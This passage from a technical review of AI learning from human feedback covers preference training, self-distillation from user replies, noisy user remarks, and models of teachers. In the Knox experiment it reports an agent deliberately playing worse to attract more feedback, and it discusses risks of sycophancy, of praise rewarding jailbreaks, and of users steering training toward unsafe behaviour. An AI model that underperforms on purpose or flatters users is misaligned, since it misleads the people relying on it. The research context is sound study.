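P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

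*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a critic's wording they keep. Some methods train on the complete critique, others turn it into a score for each step of the reasoning, and preference training reduces it to a single number. Tayal and colleagues show that this reduction can work very well by citing a 2022 model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

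Still, a score or a comparison loses much of the remark "Right idea, but I asked for one word". If a designer converts it into a score of −0.5 for the whole answer, training on that score alone makes every token in the answer less likely, including "Canberra", the only one the user wanted. A comparison does better if the other answer is just "Canberra", but it records only that the short answer was preferred. The reward model could learn that people like short answers, or that they dislike answers that repeat the question. It needs many more comparisons to learn that length mattered here because the user had asked for one word. If the other answer is "Sydney", people must choose between an answer of the wrong length and one that names the wrong city, and the comparison doesn't record what was wrong with the answer they chose.

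*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much the wording of feedback can affect a model's revisions. One language model inserted errors into good answers to hard questions, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% after a remark that the answer was wrong, 66% after a remark that named the problem, and 81% after one that explained how to fix it. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is all a score can convey, accounts for about a third of the improvement. Qwen3-8B used the remarks only to revise the answers and didn't train on them.

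### Rereading an answer in the light of the reply

A language model can often tell what was wrong with its answer once the user has complained. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training signal. After the user replies, they give the model the original conversation again, together with the reply, and tell it to use this future message as a guide. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the program goes through the old answer token by token and compares how likely the model finds each one with and without the reply:

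A_i = log ( π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) )

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's reply, y_i is the i-th token of the answer, and y_<i are the tokens before it. The signal is positive for a token that becomes more likely and negative for one that becomes less likely. It replaces the advantage in the same kind of update that COACH makes with a trainer's button presses.

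In one example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The table uses invented probabilities to show how the signals might look.

| Token in the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
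| comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| full stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model continued instead of stopping. The later words get little of it because each word's probability depends on the text before it. After "YES, water is", the obvious next word is "wet", whether or not the user likes the sentence. Training makes the comma less likely after "YES" without making "YES" less likely, whereas a single bad score for the whole answer would have made both less likely.

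In *distillation*, one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. Here a model learns to reproduce the probabilities it has when shown the reply, so the method is *self-distillation*. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, adjusting each token's probability by its signal has the same effect as moving the model's probabilities towards those it would have after seeing the reply.

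Nobody has to classify a reply beforehand as praise, a command or an explanation. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got strongly negative signals. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the signals stayed close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the change of subject.

The results depend on what the rereading model is given. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), which covers agents that take many steps, a rereading model given a complete successful attempt rewards the agent for copying that attempt instead of making the right decision at the current step, and the agent can end up worse than before training. The paper's remedy is to compress later events into short feedback for each step. *MIMESIS* (2026) also uses short coaching notes, drawn from a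 simulated user's reactions, alongside an ordinary task reward. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) derives both a score for the whole answer and token-by-token signals from the same reply, and reports significant gains from combining them.

### Training on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 answers that users had replied to. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. Older models had generated the answers, so each of the four models had to evaluate text it hadn't produced.

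The table gives scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's answers above a reference model's. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as those about format. The hard prompts are mathematics and coding tasks.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
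| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, earlier version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, later version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less reliable at inferring what a user's reply implies about the model's answer.

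Training Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in the same conversations halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement doesn't come from imitating the older models. The filtering helped. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-4B learned from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges it beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. But Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the method would please people.

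### The link to a hidden reward

This method seems to do without a reward, but Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a derivation in which the signal recovers a reward hidden in the user's mind. It rests on two assumptions. One is that the user chooses a reply o with probability

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y),

where p(o | x) is how common that reply is across all answers, r is the hidden reward, and Z(x, y) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other assumption is that the model revises its probabilities like a perfect Bayesian reasoner when it sees the reply:

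π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) = p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Together, these make the signal for a whole answer equal to r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y). Its average over the user's possible replies is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the average reward for the answer. A model that increases the signal therefore appears to increase the user's reward too.

Z depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison between two answers. Suppose the model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. Users reply "thanks" to 90% of the good answers and "no" to 90% of the bad ones, so half of all replies are "no". When a user says "no" to a bad answer, the signal is log(0.9 / 0.5), or +0.59, and training makes the bad answer *more* likely. Averaged over replies, the good and the bad answer both get a signal of +0.37, because the entire difference in reward between them is in Z.

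This happens because a perfect Bayesian reasoner would infer from "no" that the user had probably seen the bad answer. A real language model given "no" as guidance is more likely to respond to it by writing something else. The method therefore seems to work because language models don't behave as the derivation assumes. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and offer the derivation as an interpretation, so the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

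### Are users' remarks too noisy?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had already reached a discouraging conclusion about learning from such remarks. They studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat mostly contains everyday use, while LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare.

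The praise was also a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, much of it came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it did. A method that simply makes praised answers more likely would reinforce this rule-breaking. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained two models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. One of the models, Vicuna-7B, improved barely or not at all on short questions and got worse on long ones.

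The next experiment tested whether the content of complaints was more useful. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. A reward model preferred the complaint-based version in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it was given just the original request.

Training on the rewritten answers gave similar results. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.38 on a set of short questions after training on answers rewritten from scratch, and 6.86 after training on answers that took complaints into account. On longer and harder questions, it scored 28.0 with the answers from scratch and 23.4 with the complaint-based ones. The complaint-based answers led to lower scores on the hard questions for both models and both collections. Liu and colleagues suggest that these questions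 already contain precise instructions, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the remarks are useful and that the problem is with the judges. They took 1,000 critical remarks from real conversations and had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise the criticised answers with and without access to the remark. A judge model that could see the remark decided whether each revision had dealt with it. Access to the remark raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

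The same judge model then compared the revisions without seeing the remark. In some pairs, only the revision that used the remark fixed the problem, so the judge should always have chosen it. It did so in only 34% of these pairs for the large model and 54% for the small one. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the revision that didn't fix the problem.

One explanation is that a judge tends to miss errors that a similar model can't fix without feedback. The large model, acting as judge, picked the small model's corrected answer 88% of the time when the small model could fix the error by itself, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. Judges also seem to favor improvements in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback.

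This argument is strong for the errors the researchers inserted themselves, because they knew what needed fixing. Even then, the judge model chose the large model's corrected answer in only 55% of the pairs where it should have. Human checks of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well with the judge's verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The evidence from real conversations is much weaker. Kappa was only 0.24 there, and both the 89% and the 34% depend on verdicts that people often disputed. The test also favours revisions made with the remark, since it measures whether a revision responded to the remark and only one of the two versions was written with it. A model would therefore pass even if it obeyed a mistaken complaint.

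The 1,000 remarks were also selected from a larger set. A model judged that only 47.9% of the remarks in that set should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the researchers left out the rest. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the remark is useful for that user, but the model shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan recipes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a remark can help a model repair the answer it refers to. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model. Liu and colleagues trained one and tested how well it answered other people's questions. For them, a lesson that applies to only one user counts as noise, even if it is clear.

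Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval after self-distillation, but some of that gain may reflect style because a judge model chooses between answers. The model gained 1.3 points on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check. The IFEval result is better evidence that remarks from some users can improve answers for others, but it suggests a much smaller effect.

### Training models to take a hint

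A model has to interpret a remark before it can learn from it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes two leading models that were each told to "be concise" after giving a long explanation. One shortened its explanation. The other replied that it would be concise from then on, without shortening the explanation. The request was ambiguous, as "Forward!" was for the dog.

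One approach treats the use of feedback as a skill that a model can practise. One copy of a model plays a student who tries to solve a problem, and another plays a teacher who has seen the solution. Whenever the student gets the answer wrong, the teacher gives a hint without revealing the solution. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within a fixed number of turns, and 0 otherwise. The hint becomes part of the student's state and is never converted into a number. The student earns more reward by making good use of it.

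Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way on mathematics alone. Its success rate on language puzzles, with a teacher giving hints, rose from 42% to 56%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without hints left it at 42%. On programming problems, the new training raised its success rate from 33% to 37%. In one example, the original model received detailed hints about an equation and gave the same wrong answer three times. The trained model changed its answer after each hint and got it right on the third attempt.

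The researchers also trained a model to predict what the teacher would say, which let it criticise and correct its own answers. It did better this way than with hints from a teacher who knew the solution. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant similarly drafts an answer, predicts the user's reply and revises the draft before showing it. The user replies only to the final version, so during training a simulated user has to reply to the discarded drafts.

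Practice with a teacher also helps a model handle incomplete requests. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) tested the model Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems. It solved 92.0% when it saw the whole problem at once but only 62.7% when a simulated user revealed the problem piece by piece. Training in student-teacher dialogues raised the second figure to 69.9%, although every training problem was complete from the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to only 63.7%.

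The trained model still asked few questions, so Cook and colleagues added a preliminary stage. They used the solution to help generate useful questions, replaced some of the student's wrong answers with these questions, and trained the model on the resulting dialogues first. After both stages, the model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask for missing information.

All this training used problems with answers that a program could check. The teacher also had the solution, so the training did little to teach the student when to reject a hint. A user may be wrong, and a model that has learned to accept every correction could abandon a good answer. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Tayal and colleagues see a similar danger in other methods that train on complete critiques.

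Anything the model learns from a hint also lasts only until the conversation ends. The training makes it better at using hints in general, but a user has to repeat an explanation in each new conversation unless another method, such as self-distillation, changes the model permanently.

### When learning from users makes a model worse

A model that keeps what it learns also keeps its mistakes. Kongsilp's experiments with small language models that trained every night covered 127 simulated lives, some a year long. In most lives, the model had to find and buy products in an online shop. A model trained only on attempts that had truly succeeded rose from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

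Models that judged their own attempts also improved during the first week but then lost most of that gain, even when they could take the user's reaction into account. Five such models continued for a year and ended with an average of 5 points, below where they had started.

A separate network that judged users' reactions sometimes did better, but a few early errors, such as mistaking polite thanks for approval, could ruin a model. Of the 20 models assigned such a network in the shop, seven trained on at least one failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with 3 points or fewer. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28 points, and it had never trained on anything.

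Across 97 of the lives, models whose lessons contained more failures scored much lower after two weeks, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can produce only failures to learn from. The results from the first night are more convincing because all the models started at about the same level.

Keeping failures out of the lessons wasn't enough in the long run. A stricter network accepted only clear verdicts, and four of its five models had between 53 and 60 points after two weeks. By day 60 they had between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models that learned from the true outcome. The shortage of lessons may have caused the decline, but nobody has tested this.

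Correct lessons can also be unbalanced. In a customer-service task, the larger of the two models learned only from conversations that had truly succeeded, and nearly three-quarters of these were about airline bookings. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% with airline customers but fell from 32% to 10% with telephone customers, whom it never served in training.

These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated. A few bad lessons may do less damage to larger models, but size doesn't help with failures that users can't see. Self-distillation can't detect these failures, because a satisfied reply doesn't make any part of the model's answer less likely. Users can also abuse the method deliberately. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their signal doesn't distinguish honest feedback from replies meant to steer the model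 towards unsafe behaviour.

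## What the learner assumes about the teacher, and the teacher about the learner

A learner's *teacher model* is its set of assumptions about how a teacher's signals depend on what the teacher wants. A language model that learns from every reply assumes that users mean what they write. Advise assumes that a teacher's mistakes are independent, and TAMER works best if the teacher always gives about the same praise for the same step.

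Teachers also make assumptions about how the learner learns, and these can be just as wrong. An owner who thinks the dog learns from each "good dog" will teach differently from one who thinks it learns overnight.

### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one teacher model for nearly every kind of teaching. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, and assume that a teacher picks an option more often the better it suits the teacher's goal:

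P(c | R) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the signal the teacher gave, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The mapping ψ turns each signal, such as the word "Forward!", into the behaviour it stands for, such as a walk to the house, because a reward function can't score the word itself. R(ψ(c)) is the total reward for that behaviour under a possible reward function R. If a signal fits several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

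The number β, which takes the place of 1/λ in the inverse reinforcement learning formula, measures how reliably the teacher picks the best option. If one of two options is worth one point more than the other, a teacher with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a teacher with a β of 3 does so 95% of the time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the teacher settles for a good enough option. Of all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best by a given amount on average, the formula describes the one that requires the fewest other assumptions.

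| Signal | Options the teacher chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route the teacher could have shown | That route |
| Praise or scolding | Praise, scolding | Praise: what the agent did. Scolding: what the teacher expected it to do |
| Command | Every command the teacher might have given | All routes that fit the command, each equally likely |
| Switching the agent off | Off, or no action | Off: what the agent did so far, then standing still. No action: what it was about to do |

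The row for praise is based on the finding that people judge a step against what the learner usually does. Suppose the dog walks through the flowers and β is 1. An owner who expected it to take the path, worth one point more, scolds it 73% of the time. An owner who expected it to dig up the flowers, worth one point less, praises it 73% of the time. If the dog did what the owner expected, praise and scolding are equally likely, so the response carries no information. Interpreting the response is difficult because the dog has to know what the owner expected.

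When a learner interprets a command, the options the teacher passed over matter as much as the one the teacher chose. "Keep off the flowers!" fits both a dog that takes the path to the house and a dog that never leaves the gate. Suppose one owner gives two points only for taking the path, and another gives two points only for staying at the gate. Averaged over those two behaviors, the command is worth one point to each owner. But the second owner could have called "Stay!", which is worth two. If the only other command is "Go to the house!" and β is 1, the first owner says "Keep off the flowers!" 42% of the time and the second 24%. The command is therefore evidence that the dog should go to the house. The pragmatic listener in the mushroom game reasons the same way.

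Even the state of a room can be a signal. If a robot can reach its goal over paving or carpet, and the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding the carpet.

All this depends on the designer getting the list of options right. The teacher sees the list only in a comparison. In the other cases the designer has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the robot learn the wrong reward.

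### Adding praise to a command

A shared formula makes it easy to combine signals. If they are independent once the goal is known, the learner just multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose the owner wants the dog either in the house or waiting on the doorstep, and the dog considers these equally likely. The owner calls "Forward!", which has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is the house and 0.3 if it is the doorstep. The dog takes a step and the owner says "good dog", which has a probability of 0.7 if the goal is the house and 0.4 if it is the doorstep. Multiplying the two probabilities for each goal gives 0.56 for the house and 0.12 for the doorstep, so the probability that the owner wants the dog in the house is now 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 0.82.

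But the owner may have said "good dog" only because the dog obeyed. Such praise is equally likely whichever goal the owner has, so it provides no evidence about the goal beyond the command itself. The right answer is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73.

The difference can change what the dog should do. If a correct guess earns one point and a wrong one loses three, acting on the guess earns 0.29 points on average when the probability of being right is 0.82, but loses 0.09 when it is 0.73. A dog that counts the praise as fresh evidence goes in, but it should wait for another word from the owner. The error grows with repetition: after ten rounds of praise for obedience, the dog would be 99.9% sure of the house, although the right figure would still be 73%.

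Misjudging the teacher's reliability has a similar effect. Suppose the owner is on the telephone and calls "Forward!" with a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the house and 0.5 if it is the doorstep. Even if the praise is independent of the command, the probability that the goal is the house is only 0.68. If the praise merely repeats the command, the probability is 0.55. A dog that overestimates the owner's reliability and also treats the repeated praise as independent puts the probability at 0.82 instead of 0.55, and it cannot detect the error from its calculation.

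Jeon and colleagues point out that assuming independence is reasonable when the designer decides which kind of feedback to ask for. The assumption fails when people can choose, because their choice is informative. They simulated a robot near lava and a user who could either correct its route or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, the user switched it off. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch.

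The robot gained more from interpreting the simulated user's choice between the two kinds of feedback when the user chose more carefully. If the user chose at random, interpreting the choice left the robot with badly wrong beliefs. Real people may also choose a kind of feedback for reasons unrelated to the goal. For example, the Arizona group's teachers fell back on commands when their student couldn't answer.

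### A better description of people can make a worse learner

A learner also has to decide whether a person is trying to teach it at all. The proof by Milli and Dragan that it is safer not to assume so takes three steps. Call a robot *pedagogic* if it expects to be taught and *literal* if it doesn't, and write U(person, robot) for how well a pair does together:

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pedagogic)

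The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a person who teaches is, by definition, at least as helpful to a literal robot as one who doesn't. The two mismatched pairs come second and fourth, so a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't.

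The pedagogic robot had no advantage in the coloured grid even with people who were trying to teach, and the proof doesn't explain why. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a more accurate model, in which people teach on half their moves and just do the task on the other half. This model fitted the people who were trying to teach much better, but the robot's results with them didn't improve.

Milli and Dragan also show that a model can predict people better and still be worse for working out what they want. Their abstract example fits an owner who wants the dog either in the house or in the garden, and who signals by pointing, whistling or clapping. In nine recorded cases, the owner wanted the dog in the house three times, pointing twice and whistling once, and in the garden six times, whistling twice and clapping four times.

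One model has these frequencies exactly right. Another wrongly has the owner whistling for the garden two times in three instead of one in three. Pointing and clapping reveal the goal under either model, so only the whistles matter. If the dog starts by thinking the two goals equally likely, the accurate model leaves it at 50% after a whistle, while the inaccurate one gives the garden a probability of two thirds. Two of the three whistles did mean the garden, so the inaccurate model does better. It gives the three correct goals a joint probability of 0.148, against 0.125. (The paper prints a wrong exponent here, which would reverse the result.)

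The example works only because the dog also wrongly believes that the goals are equally common, when the owner wanted the garden in six cases out of nine. The error about whistling happens to offset this one. With the belief about goals corrected, the accurate model does better again, by 0.148 to 0.128. So a better teacher model can do harm when it removes one of two errors that had been cancelling out. These two errors can't explain the result on the coloured grid, where every combination of rewards came up equally often, and nobody has identified what does.

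### Which signals to give, and where

Different kinds of feedback are useful at different stages. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison and always chose the one it expected to rule out more possible rewards. Demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same question from the teacher's side. With only five signals of one kind, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one shows that a route is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited signals, comparisons did best, because demonstrations show only the best routes and can leave open which of two bad routes is worse.

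Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward undetermined. For example, a dog walked only in a garden without a pond can't learn how its owner feels about swimming. Their algorithm therefore first chooses a few environments that together reveal all the relevant differences, then chooses the feedback to give in each.

They tested the algorithm on 50 small grid worlds and 50 mazes with lava, keeping ten of each for the final test. In the unfamiliar grid worlds, learners taught by the algorithm earned as much reward as a learner that knew the true reward, and in the mazes they earned almost as much. Learners given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. The algorithm also needed slightly fewer environments, for example 4.3 instead of 5.2 when it taught by demonstration in the grid worlds.

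Random comparisons worked particularly poorly in the lava mazes because two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Emergency stops were more informative because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava.

The teacher in all these tests was a program that knew the true reward and never made a mistake. Its β in the formula above is infinite, so each signal rules out every reward function that disagrees with it. If a person misjudged a single comparison, the learner would permanently rule out the true reward. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to later work.

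### What people expect of a learner

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, reasoned that people will teach a learner best if it works the way they expect. They recruited 791 people online and asked each to train three cartoon dogs in a garden. The garden was a row of four tiles, with the door to the dog's home at the right-hand end. Each dog had 40 steps in which to learn to go right from every tile.

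The dog started on the tile beside the door and returned there each time it went home, so a teacher who simply rewarded it for going home would rarely see it on the other three tiles. The best strategy was to drive the dog to the far end first and then teach it to come back.

Arrows on the screen showed the dog's action values and its current plan. For some participants, the arrows also changed as they moved the feedback slider, before they committed to a value. Four of the six kinds of dog used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.9 and different discount factors. The other two ignored future rewards and kept either the sum or the average of all the feedback each move had received.

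| Type of dog | Trained successfully with preview | Trained successfully without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount factor 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Sum of all feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Average of all feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

Far-sighted dogs are confusing because they can learn to like a move they were scolded for, if it leads to a place where they can earn praise. Suppose the teacher drives the dog away from the door by giving +1 for a step left, which raises the value of that step to 0.9. The dog then steps back to the right, and the teacher scolds it with −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, the step back has a value of −0.45, as the teacher would expect. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 ×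 0.9), or +0.28.

The dogs that kept a sum or an average were also short-sighted and did badly, so short-sightedness isn't enough by itself. Their estimates of a move's value changed slowly. After three rewards of +1 and one scolding of −1 for the same move, the sum is 2 and the average is 0.5, whereas the Q-learning dog values the move at −0.80. Letting the latest feedback almost replace earlier feedback helps when the teacher has to undo the first half of the lesson. In Ho and colleagues' garden task, which required no such reversal, a learner much like the one that kept a sum had done better than the reward maximisers.

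Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume the learner is predictable and that they can control it from one moment to the next. They support this with a proof that a perfect teacher could train every Q-learner equally fast, in 11 steps on average in this garden. If so, differences in success must come from the human teachers. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while the participants' slider only ran from −1 to +1. People may also fail to train a far-sighted dog because the calculations are hard, even if they have no mistaken beliefs about the dog.

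The preview had no detectable effect on how often people succeeded (p = 0.42), but it slightly shortened successful training, for instance from 25.2 to 22.0 steps with the most far-sighted dog. Even at their best, people needed nearly twice the optimal 11 steps. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers left out 203 dogs that had learned in fewer steps than the best strategy takes on average. A skilled teacher would sometimes beat that average.

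### Believing in the pupil

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether it matters if people think the agent is learning. They told 27 students that they were training a TAMER agent to play Tetris. They told another 30 that they were criticising a recording of an agent, although the agent was learning from them too. Some of the researchers expected teachers to make less effort once the agent played reasonably well, and others expected teachers to pay closer attention.

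The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. The researchers calculated that these results were more than four times as likely if the roles made no difference as they were if the roles did.

A second experiment tested whether the learner's behaviour matters more than its status. One agent always made the move it predicted would earn the most praise. Another deliberately made worse moves when its trainer's feedback dropped off. A third made worse moves to the same extent, but on a schedule copied from another trainer's session.

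Across all the trainers included in the analysis, misbehaviour had no significant effect on how often people gave feedback, and both misbehaving agents learned to play worse than the well-behaved one. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game. In this subset, the attention-seeking agent received more feedback than the well-behaved one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). This comparison included 10 trainers in one group and 16 in the other, selected by how well their agents had learned to play.

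This is weak support for the researchers' suggestion that an agent can misbehave to get more feedback. Even if it works, the extra feedback may teach the agent to tell bad moves from worse ones, when it needs to tell the best move from the second best. The trainers may also have become frustrated and judged less carefully.

### When the teacher sees learning that isn't there

An agent can start learning well before its progress is visible. The Q-learning dog in the first garden updates its values on the first walk, but the value of going forward from the gate doesn't rise until the third. An owner who watches the dog at the gate might conclude after two walks that biscuits don't work.

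*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a four-point scale for how closely teaching and learning are tied together. At the lowest point, the robot doesn't learn from the session at all. At the second, it learns once, after the session is over. At the third, it learns at intervals during the session, and at the highest, it learns continuously. Researchers rate each system twice, once by when its program actually changes and once by when a teacher would think it has changed. A difference between the two ratings shows where a teacher is likely to be misled.

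Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 studies from the reference list of Baraka and colleagues' survey. The robot closest to a purely continuous learner didn't learn at all. Its gaze made it look attentive, so people wasted effort adjusting their demonstrations and timing to suit it. In another study, the robot learned only after the session but moved to a new position between trials. People who taught it cared more about varying their demonstrations than people whose robot stayed put, and their data were more useful.

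A misleading appearance can therefore make people teach better or waste their time, depending on whether the robot eventually uses what they taught. The scale is a helpful checklist for designers, but it doesn't yet predict the size of either effect. The 20 studies also differed in many other ways, so the review can't isolate the timing of learning as the cause.

### A better teacher model or a more open learner

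Improving the learner's model of the teacher can reduce these misunderstandings. This worked well for I-SABL, which inferred what each trainer meant by silence and could check its inferences in situations where it was already fairly sure of the right action. The robot in the coloured grid had no such check, and a more accurate model of people did not help it. A learner that can't test its model of the teacher does better with a simple model, a modest β and an allowance that two signals in a row may be the same signal repeated.

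The other remedy is to let the teacher see what the learner has understood. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tried two displays in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. Their 51 participants trained a Tetris agent over the internet for up to a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent cleared in each game, and the other 19 saw a chart of how uncertain it was about each move. The agent counted a move as uncertain if the board looked unlike those it had already received feedback on.

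| Display | Feedback compared with no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 926.5 |
| The agent's score | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| The agent's uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |

The people who saw the uncertainty chart gave nearly five times as much feedback as people without a chart, yet their agents played worst. The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the ranking could be due to chance, but Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Any feedback, good or bad, made the uncertainty bar shrink, and people seem to have tried to shrink the bar instead of improving the agent's play. They commented on a much wider range of boards, including many with a hump in the middle that a good player would avoid. People who saw the score concentrated their feedback on fewer kinds of board.

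Showing people the learner's inner workings has helped little so far. Chuang and colleagues' participants could see every action value and still failed about half the time with the easiest dog. A display of results looks more promising, but teachers can learn from it only that something is wrong.

None of these displays showed what the learner thought the teacher wanted, which is the estimate that a false assumption about the teacher distorts. The dog that is 82% sure the house is the goal can't tell from its own calculation that it has counted the same evidence twice. If it looked at the door before going in, an owner who wanted it on the doorstep could say "no". The dog would still have to interpret that word, but with only two possible goals and its current guess visible to the owner, it would interpret the word correctly even with a poor model of the teacher.
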